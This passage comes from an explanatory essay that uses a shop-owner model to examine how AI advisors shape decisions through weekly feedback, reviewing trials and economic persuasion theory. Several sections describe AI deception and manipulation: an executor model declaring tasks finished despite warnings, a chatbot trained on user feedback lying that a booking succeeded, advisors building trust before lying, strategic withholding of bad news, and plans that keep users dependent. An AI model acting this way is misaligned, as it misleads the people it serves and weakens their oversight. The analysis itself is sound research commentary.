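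Shocks make a reliable test more expensive. If shocks follow a bell curve and a typical one is £100, the owner who goes by whether takings rose or fell will get the direction right about 69% of the time when the test moves takings by £50. A test that moves takings by £200 raises that to about 98%, but she may lose £200 to find out.

Finding the best balance between acting and learning usually takes far too much computation. Bania's shortcut is to replan as before, but to subtract from the expected cost a bonus proportional to how much information the plan should produce. With a bonus of zero, this is ordinary replanning. The method found the optimal solution to both of the small problems he tested it on, which is encouraging, but running a shop is much more complex.

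A chatbot asked "what should I do next?" may not consider what the owner would learn from a step, but the owner can ask for that directly, with a question like "what could I try this week that would tell us whether my prices are too low?" A contingency plan can also include a test, such as "raise prices in week one, and reverse the change if takings fall."

### When one language model advises another

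*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues) describes an October 2026 experiment on how much of this gain appears when the advisor is a language model. A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, was the *executor*, which did all the work and submitted the result. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, advised it. The advisor saw the task and the full record of what the executor had done so far, and replied with an assessment and some recommended next steps. Like the shop owner's advisor, it couldn't do anything itself.

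The executor could receive advice before its next instruction, when it got stuck, and just before it handed in its work. Sowietzki and colleagues compared several rules for when to give it advice. Their own system, ARIA, learned its rule by practicing on separate tasks. It sorts each point where advice is possible into one of 24 situations, based on how far along the task is, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the executor has already had advice. For each situation, it compares how often tasks succeeded with and without a consultation, and subtracts a small penalty for each consultation.

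They tested the rules on 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 40 telecom customer-service cases from τ²-bench. The table gives the average success rate over three runs.

| When the executor got advice | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Once, at the start | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| At random contact points, up to four times | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
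| At every contact point, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| When ARIA chose, up to four times | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| (The stronger model did the task itself) | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

Advice given at the start helped little or not at all. On SWE-bench it added six points, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 7.2 points, and on τ²-bench it scored slightly lower than no advice. Advice given along the way did better on all three benchmarks.

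This result seems to favor closing the loop, but the start-only executor also had less advice, with at most one consultation instead of up to four. Nobody tested four consultations at the start against four spread over the task, which would have separated the effect of feedback from the effect of more advice. The start-only executor could also still see its own results and change course, so it wasn't following a fixed plan.

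The random condition gives better evidence because it tests timing while holding the amount of advice roughly constant. On SWE-bench, the executor had 2.5 consultations per task in the random condition and 2.8 under ARIA, yet ARIA's success rate was 20 points higher. On Terminal-Bench, the amounts of advice were almost identical and the success rates differed by four points, which is within the spread between runs. On τ²-bench, ARIA was 7.5 points ahead, but the random condition had about 12% less advice.

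More than half of ARIA's consultations on SWE-bench came just before the executor handed in its work, when the advisor had a complete attempt to check. Because ARIA sometimes chose at random during training, Sowietzki and colleagues could also estimate how much a consultation at that point helped. For an executor with no visible errors and no earlier advice, it raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points. The 95% interval is very wide, from 15 to 85, and they did not adjust for having made 35 such estimates. Still, the result is consistent with advice being more useful once there are results to look at.

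Asking more often does not always improve results, even when the advisor is the stronger model. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit for the "every contact point" rule from four consultations to ten, success on SWE-bench rose by 20.7 points to 54.7%. That was higher than ARIA's 48.0%, but it took nearly twice as many consultations and cost more. Success rose by four points on Terminal-Bench and fell on τ²-bench.

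In another version of the experiment, the weaker system decided for itself when to ask for help. It asked about once every two tasks, mostly in the final third of the work, and its success rate on SWE-bench was 29.3%. People who ask an AI for help only when they feel stuck may also ask rarely and late, since they have to notice that something is wrong first, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they do.

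The most awkward result is that the executor often failed because it ignored advice. This was the main cause of 58% of failures on SWE-bench under ARIA, 71% with up to ten consultations, and 16% with random timing. Another language model assigned these causes, but Sowietzki and colleagues checked 40 cases by hand and agreed with it on 35. In the checked cases where the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track, they confirmed that the executor had received the warning and declared the task finished anyway. Ignored advice was a much rarer cause of failure on τ²-bench, at under 7% throughout.

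These results come from one pair of models in one software framework, and the executor was a model, not a person. A shop owner has her own goals, knows things about her shop that she never types in, and gets results once a week instead of an error message within seconds. The experiment supports the claim that later advice can correct errors that early advice can't, but its percentages can't be applied to shops.

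In another experiment, repeated advice from a bad advisor did harm. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model advice every five steps on how to finish in fewer steps. Without advice, the model fixed 61.2% of the test bugs in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained advisor, it needed only 13.7 steps but fixed 52.6%. After the researchers trained the advisor on the results of its advice, the model again fixed 61.2%, in 14.4 steps. The untrained advisor had as many chances to respond to the model's progress as the trained one, but its advice led the model to finish before correcting its mistakes.

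### What feedback can't repair

The Friday reports let the owner correct a step after she has taken it, if she can undo it. She can reverse a price change the next week. But if she follows the advisor's recommendation to give up the lease on the shop's second room and the landlord rents it to someone else, the advisor's next recommendation will have to be for a smaller shop.

Feedback does make some irreversible outcomes less likely. Suppose, in the model where gaps stay the same size, that the bank closes the shop for good the first time takings fall £300 below target. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the chance of closure within ten weeks is roughly one in four under the fixed plan and a little over 1% under full correction. But once the shop has closed, the owner has no u(t) left to choose. When the step itself is dangerous, as with the lease, she needs to think before she acts, because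 later reports can't replace that forethought.

The loop also can't correct results that nobody reports. The owner reports her takings, but perhaps she doesn't mention that her best assistant is exhausted or that some regulars find the new layout confusing. If the regulars' goodwill drifts with its own weekly shocks and never appears in a report, the Friday steps leave it as uncertain after ten weeks as a fixed plan would, with a variance of 10. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the controller has zero bits about it. It can even do worse than that, because the advisor may recommend steps that raise takings by using goodwill up. Results that arrive late have the same effect. A price rise in October may cost her customers in December, after the ten weeks are over. (Reports can also be wrong, and people skip steps, which weakens the loop in other ways.)

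Finally, feedback doesn't correct the goal. Touchette and Lloyd point out that control takes more than limiting entropy. For example, a shop's takings have no entropy if they are zero every week. A closed loop keeps takings near the target the owner typed in, so if that target is wrong, she is more likely to miss what she wants. Suppose the takings that would suit her best are £300 away from her target. After ten weeks, the fixed plan has about a 16% chance of landing within £100 of the better figure by luck, while full correction has about a 2% chance.

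That doesn't make the fixed plan better in this model, since chance can also move her takings £300 in the other direction, and her average squared distance from the better figure is still larger under the fixed plan (19, against 10 with feedback). A more serious problem is that real obstacles are often related to the goal being wrong. Suppose the owner asks for higher takings when she needs profit, and the advisor recommends discounts. A fixed plan might fail when the supplier refuses to send more honey on credit, which would give her a reason to look at the books. The advisor treats the refusal as one more shock to correct, and on Friday finds her another supplier. By week ten her takings are on target and she is losing money on every jar. She could have changed the goal on any Friday, but the takings she was reporting gave her no reason to.

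## How well does the loop work when a real person reports and acts?

So far the shop owner has reported the exact gap every Friday and carried out every step in full. Real people misjudge their situation, leave things out and skip steps they dislike. The shop model gives a rough idea of how much this worsens the results, and trials in which people consulted language models suggest how much of this behavior to expect.

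### Errors in the report

Suppose the gap she reports is wrong by a random amount with a mean of zero and a variance of r. The advisor takes the report at face value and recommends a step of exactly that size. The step removes the true gap but also shifts takings by the size of the error, and then the week's new shock arrives. The variance afterwards is

1 + r

The fixed plan leaves a variance of 10 after ten weeks, so it does better than full correction when r exceeds 9, that is, when the typical reporting error is more than £300.

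An error that large is possible even if she copies the takings down correctly, because the advisor needs an estimate of how much of the gap will still be there next week, and takings can be a poor guide to that. One rainy Saturday may cost her £300 and have no effect on the following week. The model counts this as a £300 reporting error, and an advisor that responds with a big promotion is correcting a problem that has already gone away.

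A better advisor would keep a running estimate of the gap, move it only part of the way towards each reported figure, and recommend a step that closes the estimated gap. A standard method called the Kalman filter finds the best weight for each report by comparing how uncertain the estimate is with how unreliable the report is. If r is 9, the weight settles at about 28%, and the variance after ten weeks is about 3.5. That is a typical miss of £190, compared with about £320 for both the fixed plan and full correction. An advisor that knows how reliable the reports are can't do worse on average than the fixed plan, because it could always ignore the reports.

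A chatbot has to estimate how reliable the owner's figures are from what she types. She can help by describing the circumstances as well as giving the total, since "£300 down, but it poured all Saturday" calls for a different answer from "£300 down".

Weighting doesn't help if the errors all go the same way. Suppose she is embarrassed about her sales and always makes them sound £100 better than they are. The advisor stops correcting when her reported sales reach the target, so her actual sales settle £100 below it. A more cautious advisor reaches the same result more slowly.

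*SIM-UT* (2026) found that this kind of report swayed medical chatbots. The researchers had simulated users describe symptoms to triage chatbots, which judge how urgently somebody needs care. At first the chatbots correctly recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child. When the simulated user then played the symptoms down, without adding any medical information, the chatbots lowered the urgency and closed the conversation without further action. This happened with all three underlying language models. The chatbots clearly treated a change of tone as new evidence, though simulations can't show how often real patients play down their symptoms.

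People also leave out facts because they don't know the facts matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a prototype called Wayfinding AI, designed to ask users for context they might not think to include. The shop's advisor could do the same by asking each Friday whether anything about the week was unusual.

### Skipped steps

Now suppose the reports are exact again, but the owner carries out only a share p of the steps, picked at random, and does nothing in the other weeks. (In Chen and colleagues' adherence model, she would fall back on her habits instead.) Each week the old gap survives with probability 1 − p, and the new shock adds 1 to the variance. In the long run these balance:

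variance = (1 − p) × variance + 1

variance = 1/p

Over ten weeks the results look like this:

| Share of steps carried out | Typical miss if gaps stay the same | Typical miss if gaps grow by a factor of 1.2 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £100 | £100 |
| 80% | £110 | £120 |
| 50% | £140 | £190 |
| 25% | £190 | £380 |
| 0% (the fixed plan) | £320 | £920 |

If gaps stay the same size, an owner who ignores half the advice still gets most of the benefit, because each Friday's step also makes up for the ones she skipped.

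Skipping steps is more dangerous when gaps grow on their own. If a gap grows by a factor of 1.2 a week, its square grows by a factor of 1.44 in each week she does nothing. If p is the chance that she carries out a given week's step, the long-run variance stays finite only if 1.44 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above about 0.31. Below that, the gap grows more during runs of skipped weeks than her occasional corrections can offset on average. Over ten weeks, though, even an owner who carries out a quarter of the steps does much better than one with a fixed plan.

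Making half of every recommended correction works better than making the full correction only half the time. If gaps stay the same size until corrected, an owner who always makes a £50 correction when the advisor recommends £100 has a long-run variance of 1.33, compared with 2 for an owner who makes the full correction in about half of the weeks.

All this assumes that she skips steps at random, which is optimistic. If she hates the idea of closing on Mondays, she will skip it every time the advisor suggests it, and repeating the suggestion won't help. She may also not admit that she skipped a step. If the advisor recommends leaflets and she leaves them in the box, but on Friday reports only that takings are flat, the advisor may wrongly conclude that leaflets don't work in her street. That mistake can distort its advice for the remaining weeks.

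### How much advice people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with the language model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. The figure was still above 60% when the advice was about something consequential or hard to reverse.

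Someone who followed one suggestion out of six could truthfully say yes, so this doesn't directly measure the share of steps people followed. It also relies on self-reports, which may overstate how much people did. In the control group, who discussed their hobbies with a chatbot, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, so talking about a real problem raised an already high figure by about 16 percentage points. The researchers also varied how the model gave its advice. The only change that reliably made a difference was letting the model see personal details and survey answers, which raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

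Following the advice brought no special benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed their advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

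Advice may influence people less when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money.

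These results are compatible because people who bring their own problem to an advisor want a suggestion, while most people probably don't need help deciding how generous to be. The shop owner is asking for help, so the 75.6% is closer to her case. But she is also spending her own money, and what people say about themselves in a survey isn't a safe basis for predicting whether she'll follow the advice.

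### People who did everything the AI recommended

A few people have tried to bring compliance as close to 100% as they could. On 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told it that it was "HustleGPT", an entrepreneurial AI with $100 and the sole goal of making as much money as possible from it. Fortune (2023) covered the experiment after it had made him famous. *HustleGPT is an AI experiment in capitalism* reproduces the full prompt, in which Fall promised to do everything the model told him and to keep it updated on the cash total. He ruled out illegal activity and manual labour. According to the blog of Mercury, a company that featured him, he wanted to "put the robot in charge and act as its servant".

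The model proposed Green Gadget Guru, a website about sustainable products that would earn money from advertising and sales commissions. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* lists the first day's spending as $8.16 for a domain name, $28 for hosting and $40 for Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The business, which later failed, had spent three quarters of its budget before the model could use any results.

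Fall's audience makes the experiment hard to interpret. He went from about 3,000 Twitter followers to more than 100,000 in ten days, according to Mercury, and the project attracted up to $7,700 in donations and investment. The cash total, the one number he had promised to report, could therefore rise by thousands of dollars without the website selling anything. This is a large reporting error of the rainy-Saturday kind, because the figure can be accurate and still be almost no evidence of whether the last step worked. HustleGPT is a useful early example of someone deliberately carrying out a model's instructions, but it was one attempt with an early model and no comparison, so we can't judge from it how well such a loop performs.

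A later experiment had much better reports. Every trading day for six months, *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?* (nathanbsmith729, 2026) gave a model the closing data for a portfolio of very small companies and let it control the holdings. Closing prices are about as exact as a report can be, but the prices of such companies swing so much that one portfolio's gain or loss over six months can't separate good advice from luck.

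OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a more carefully controlled loop. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to see whether GPT-5 could make a routine laboratory procedure more efficient. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variations on one stage of the procedure. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the best results went into the next prompt. The scientists asked clarifying questions and postponed proposals that needed materials they didn't have, but they contributed no ideas of their own.

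The best variation from the five rounds made that stage 2.6 times as efficient. For another stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 changes in a single batch and never received the results, and the best of these gave a 36-fold improvement. Together, the two changes made the whole procedure 79 times as efficient, so most of the gain came from the stage without feedback. But the second stage may have had more room for improvement, and nobody tried both methods on the same stage, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback was worth little.

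The early results were also noisy, since the scientists measured each proposal only once before the best ones went into the next round. When they retested the top eight more thoroughly, many showed smaller effects. OpenAI describes a "jackpot" dynamic, in which one lucky result could carry a whole family of variations forward. Picking the best of many noisy results is worse than responding to an ordinary noisy report, because the winner is likely to be one that measurement error made look better than it was. A shop owner who tries five small changes and tells the advisor only about the one that did best has the same problem. The strongest proposal, from round five, held up when the scientists repeated it.

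This is good evidence that a model can propose useful steps and build on earlier results when skilled people carry out its proposals and measure what happens. But the evidence comes from the company that makes the model, and it includes no comparison with scientists working on the same problem without the model. We can infer even less from it about what would happen if beginners did the work.

### Does an advisor help ordinary people?

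In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience a set of practical tasks to complete without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet only. The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

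With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that about 40% of participants would succeed with the models and 19% without. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with the models also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with the models than without.

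Participants in both groups could attempt a task as often as they liked, look at what had gone wrong and search for a remedy. So the trial measured what a language model adds to a loop that people can run themselves, not how a loop compares with a plan made in advance. The model appears to have added a modest amount.

How people used the models may explain part of this. Participants with the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users did no better than the others on the one task where the researchers could check. People with the models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right materials about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Between week two and week eight, participants with the models came to think them less helpful,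 while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. If the shop owner's trust changes like this, her compliance in week two will be a poor predictor of her compliance in week eight.

The models in this trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may help beginners more. But better models won't automatically improve what people tell them or what people do with the answers. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolated what people do with the answers. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany each read a description of a real patient's symptoms and decided whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. They then decided again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so no participant could make the advice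 worse by leaving something out.

ChatGPT's advice still didn't help. Participants were right 54.8% of the time before they saw it and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. People can evidently benefit from good advice, so stubbornness alone can't explain the ChatGPT result.

Part of the explanation is that language models weren't much more accurate than the public. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of earlier tests, average accuracy on this kind of decision ranged from 58% to 70% for language models alone and from 47% to 62% for lay people alone. ChatGPT's answers also tended to make people more cautious. Of the 50 people in Kopka and colleagues' trial who changed their minds after reading one, 39 chose more urgent care. The share of self-care cases that people identified correctly fell from 16.3%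 to 8.1% with ChatGPT but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada. In separate interviews, one participant had been fairly sure that the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible causes first.

### Refusing bad advice

The other 249 people in the ChatGPT group kept their first answer. This protected those who were right when the advice was wrong, but harmed those who were wrong when the advice was right. The language model that received ARIA's advice also often failed by ignoring it.

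The shop model can include both effects. Suppose three quarters of the advisor's steps close the gap and the rest are exactly backwards and double it. If gaps otherwise stay the same size, an owner who carries out every step will typically miss by £320 after ten weeks, the same as with the fixed plan. Skipping steps at random makes no difference, because she loses as much by skipping good steps as she gains by skipping bad ones.

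She does better only if she can tell good steps from bad ones. The typical miss falls to £230 if she carries out 60% of the good steps and 40% of the bad ones, and rises to £450 if those percentages are reversed. Her judgement helps less as the advisor gets better. Once more than about 82% of the steps are good, she would do better to carry out all of them than to carry out 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones.

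Some evidence suggests that people can filter out wrong advice. Kopka and colleagues found that among participants who started with the right answer and then got wrong advice from ChatGPT, 22 out of 36 (61%) kept their answer. They also report that 57% of those who started with a wrong answer and got correct advice switched to the right one, but this figure is doubtful. They give the count as 38 out of 52, which is 73%. Neither percentage fits the overall result, because only 50 people changed their answer at all and accuracy didn't rise, so at most 25 can have moved from wrong to right. The 61% should therefore be treated with some caution too.

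*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. People may still adopt bad advice that comes with plausible reasons, and a chatbot can give a plausible reason for almost anything. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice with around 100 participants, concludes that users can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot is inaccurate.

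The owner of a struggling shop may know more about her own business than those participants knew about medicine. She has met her customers, and she can reject a step for reasons she never put in a report. A trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya shows how much this kind of judgement matters. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that half of them could consult a GPT-4-based advisor through WhatsApp between May and November 2023. The others got a standard business guide, which is closer to a fixed plan but wasn't written for their particular businesses.

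*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI advisor had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the advisor, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. These figures come from splitting the sample, so they are less certain than the overall result. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions the owners chose to carry out, rather than from the questions they asked or the advice they got.

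The advisor answered each question with three to five numbered recommendations, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, so an owner could follow its advice every time and still pick the worst item on every list. The shop owner went to her advisor because her sales were slipping, which makes her more like the owners who lost money.

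## How can an advisor adapt its influence over many answers?

Whether the shop owner carries out a step depends partly on how the advisor words it. Someone writing a fixed plan has to choose the wording before the owner has replied to anything, but an advisor she consults every Friday can base its wording on one reply by the second week and nine by the tenth.

### Two kinds of owner

Suppose half of shop owners respond to figures and the other half to stories about similar shops, and the advisor can present any step either way. An owner accepts a step with probability 0.8 if the presentation is the kind she responds to and 0.2 if it isn't.

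A single plan written for whoever asks has to use one presentation throughout, so on average owners accept half of its steps:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

If the advisor picks the right presentation with probability q, the chance of acceptance is

0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

An earlier reply that identifies her kind with 75% accuracy therefore raises acceptance to 65%. Identifying her kind with certainty would raise it to 80%.

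The advisor doesn't need to ask what kind of person she is. If she acted on a step that came with figures, there is an 80% chance that she is the figures kind, and the same is true if she ignored a step that came with a story. More replies improve the guess:

| Earlier replies | Chance of guessing her kind correctly | Chance that she accepts the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
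| 3 | 90% | 74% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% |
| 9 | 98% | 79% |

Over ten Fridays she accepts about 7.2 steps on average instead of 5, and more than half of the improvement appears after a single reply. The 0.8 and 0.2 are invented, though, and only experiments can show how strongly such matching affects real people. The example also exaggerates the advantage a little, because a written plan could include both the figures and the story.

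This calculation doesn't depend on whether the steps are good. In the shop model where gaps stay the same size, higher compliance helps if every step is right but makes things worse if more than a quarter of the steps are exactly backwards.

### What else the advisor can adjust

The advisor can also choose which results to ask about. Suppose the owner tracks five figures, such as takings, customer numbers and the size of the average sale, and each is as likely to rise as to fall in any week, independently of the others. On average, at least one will rise in 31 weeks out of 32. An advisor that always asks her to say more about a figure that went up will have good news to discuss almost every Friday, even if the steps it suggests do nothing. The news would all be true, and she would reasonably conclude that the advice was working.

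Another way to keep her confident is to change what counts as success. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users. In one example, a user asked it to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

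If opening the shop on Sundays loses money for three weeks, the advisor might then say that the real purpose was to make the shop better known. That could be right. Feedback doesn't correct a badly chosen goal, so a useful advisor will sometimes have to suggest a new one. But it is suspicious if the goal changes whenever a step fails, and always to something the step achieved.

Finally, the advisor can influence her by pointing to the work she has already done. Many people treat the time or money they have spent as a reason to spend more, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy, and "you've already put six weeks into this" appeals to it. But past effort can also influence someone who doesn't commit the fallacy, because less work remains.

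### Bad news in week four

In *Moving the Goalposts*, Ely and Szydlowski (2020) work out how to exploit this. In their model, a worker doesn't know how much effort a task will take. A "principal" does know, and wants the worker to keep going for as long as possible. The principal can influence the worker only by releasing information over time, following a rule it commits to in advance. The worker knows the rule, draws the correct conclusions from it and can quit at any moment.

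In a version for the shop, a food guide will list the shop if it meets the guide's standard. The listing is worth £700 to the owner, and each week of work costs her £100. The guide's inspector comes only once, when she invites him, and she can't judge whether the shop is ready. Some shops need five weeks of work, which leaves the owner £200 better off, and others need ten, which leaves her £300 worse off. The advisor knows which group her shop belongs to, but the owner knows only that 20 shops in 100 need five weeks, so she won't start without more information.

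If the advisor tells all 100 owners the truth on the first day, 20 of them work for five weeks each, for a total of 100 weeks. It can get more work by also encouraging some owners who need ten weeks. If it can send only one message, it can encourage eight of them. The odds are then just good enough for all 28 owners to work for five weeks, for a total of 140 weeks.

The advisor does much better with two messages. On the first day, it encourages the 20 and 13 of the others, and tells the remaining 67 the truth. An encouraged owner has a 20 in 33 chance of needing only five weeks, and on average she comes out very slightly ahead, so she starts. At the end of week four, the advisor tells the 13 that they need ten weeks. The remaining six weeks will cost £600 and the listing is worth £700, so they carry on. The projects take 230 weeks in total. Each of the 13 ends up £300 worse off, on a project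 she would have turned down on the first day if she had known it needed ten weeks.

In this example, the advisor never says anything false and no owner makes a mistake. Reading the advisor's rule in advance wouldn't protect an owner either, because owners in the model already know it. Knowing the rule does ensure that owners don't lose on average, but an owner who doesn't know it has no such assurance.

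The scheme depends on the principal's promise to deliver bad news at a set time. When that time comes, the principal would rather delay further, and a worker who foresees this may never start. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, show how to get the same result without a binding promise. In their numerical example, a task takes either one or two units of time, and after an encouraging first message the worker expects it to take 4/3. Under Ely and Szydlowski's rule, that expectation stays at 4/3 until time 0.75 and then, if the task is hard, jumps to 2. Under gradual disclosure, news that the task is easy may arrive at any moment before then, and each moment without it makes the worker slightly more pessimistic, until the expectation reaches 2 at time 0.75. The worker puts in the same effort in both cases, but with gradual disclosure the principal never gains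 by departing from the plan.

The gradual version is more like a series of Friday chats, since the owner can't hold a chatbot to a ten-week promise. Every week, it would look to her as if the project needed a bit longer than she had thought.

Withholding information can also work when the person doesn't know how well she has done so far. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2025) studies a worker whose performance is measured as all-or-nothing. The best scheme they find starts with a "silent phase", in which the worker gets no feedback and works non-stop. It ends with a phase of full transparency, in which she stops once she reaches a threshold.

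These results apply only partly to the shop. The owner reads the till herself, so the advisor can't hide her takings from her. For the results to apply, the advisor must also know something she doesn't, like the guide's standard, but a chatbot often won't know how long a project will take. The advisor also needs a reason to prefer longer work, which it wouldn't have if it aimed only to help her.

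### Accurate until it pays to deceive

An advisor that withholds or distorts information needs the owner to keep listening. In *Engagement Maximization* (2022), a model of online platforms, users who expect never to get anything useful won't start using a platform. So even an advisor with bad intentions has a reason to be useful.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers a person who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by their actions. The other person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes the repeated game that Sobel introduced. The adviser may be good or bad, and Sobel assumes that a good adviser tells the truth. A bad adviser, whose interests are opposed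 to the listener's, sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

The size of the stakes affects when a hostile advisor lies. In a simplified version, the advisor gains £50 if it misleads the owner about an ordinary step and £1,000 if it misleads her about the bank loan in week seven. After each step she finds out whether the advice was honest, and after one lie she never listens again. The advisor can therefore lie only once, so it does best to give advice as accurate as a friend's for the first six weeks and then lie about the loan.

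She then can't use six accurate weeks to predict the seventh, because a friend and this enemy would both have been accurate for those six weeks. A good record is evidence of a friend only to the extent that an enemy would have been likely to lie during it. But if she starts out thinking a friend and an enemy are equally likely, and an enemy has a 20% chance of lying each week, six accurate weeks raise the probability of a friend from 50% to 79%.

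A real shop owner is easier to deceive for two reasons. Her takings vary by about £100 from week to week in the shop model, so she can mistake the effect of a lie that costs her £50 for bad luck, and the advisor may get away with several such lies. The advisor may also have some control over when the big decision comes. Atakan et al. (2020) give the example of a financial adviser who sets the stakes by controlling the client's investment opportunities. The shop's advisor could likewise wait until the owner trusts it before mentioning a loan.

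Adapting to the owner's trust can make a well-meaning advisor less honest. In Morris's model, a good advisor has the same preferences as the listener, but the listener suspects that the advisor may be a bad one who always pushes in one direction. If the owner suspects the advisor of pushing loans, every recommendation to borrow lowers the owner's trust, even if it turns out to be right, and later advice then has less influence. Suppose the advisor's information is right 90% of the time. In the last round of the model, a listener who is 50% sure that the advisor is good will give a recommendation to borrow a 63% chance of being right, and one who is 90% sure will give it 83%. A good advisor may therefore advise against a sensible loan now to keep her influence for later. If she cares enough about her reputation, her first-round advice carries no information.

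### Plans that bring the owner back

An advisor might keep the owner coming back even if nobody designed it to. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Tools versus agents* (2012), a reply to Karnofsky's proposal for "tool" AI. A program that searches for the most effective plan will consider every resource its user has, and one of those resources is the program itself. Almost any plan works better if a capable AI oversees it, so plans that bring the user back for more advice will score highly. Armstrong concluded that the AI may have no preferences of its own, but that its plans will in effect favour certain future uses of the AI. (He also argued that such a search would avoid plans that people might stop midway.)

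He took the idea further in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), arguing that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might just involve getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. He called that an indirect way of making the tool an agent.

The shop model supports the first step of the argument, since the owner ends up much closer to her target if she reports back every Friday. Any search that ranks plans by how close she gets will correctly rank the plan that brings her back higher. The ranking can go wrong when the search compares a simple pricing scheme she can run herself with an intricate one she can run only by asking the AI every week. If the intricate scheme is expected to bring in £5 more, it ranks first, because the score leaves out how much she values her independence.

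But a chatbot may optimise each answer on its own, and then the argument depends on how answers are scored. If the score is predicted takings in week ten, the argument still holds, even if the advisor has no memory and no interest in its own future, because the prediction already includes the help that later answers will give. If the score is takings next Friday, advice after that date can't improve it, so the argument fails except for questions she might ask during the week. Such an advisor wouldn't suggest the price test either, for the same reason. If the score is how much she likes the answer, her coming back doesn't itself raise the score, although people tend to return to advisors they like.

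If the developers try several versions of the advisor and keep the one whose users return most often, their selection reintroduces the preference for return visits, even though no version ever accounted for anything beyond its current answer.

Commenters on both posts thought that Armstrong was describing a different kind of machine from the tools people use. One pointed out that if you ask Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells, it doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu. Another argued, much as Karnofsky had, that a tool only reports which plans score highest. This answers the worry that a tool will deceive its user well, but it doesn't remove the preference for return visits, because plans that bring the user back would still be at the top of an honest report. A defender of the 2014 post said that the argument certainly works in a toy setting and that the real question is how far it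 generalises, which still seems right.

### An aim, a trained habit or a repeated mistake

Suppose the owner notices in week ten that the advisor has been steering her towards the bank loan since week three. Three different causes could have produced the same ten answers.

Like the enemy in Sobel's theory, the advisor could have an aim of its own that the loan serves. It would then choose answers that advance that aim, and change its tactics if she became wary.

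The advisor could also have picked up a habit in training. Developers who train a model on paid reviewers' ratings usually give it no information about who is reviewing, so it can learn only what pleases reviewers on average. Williams and colleagues point out that when users give the feedback, the conversation contains clues about who is rating. A model can then learn to treat different people differently, as the advisor does with the two kinds of owner.

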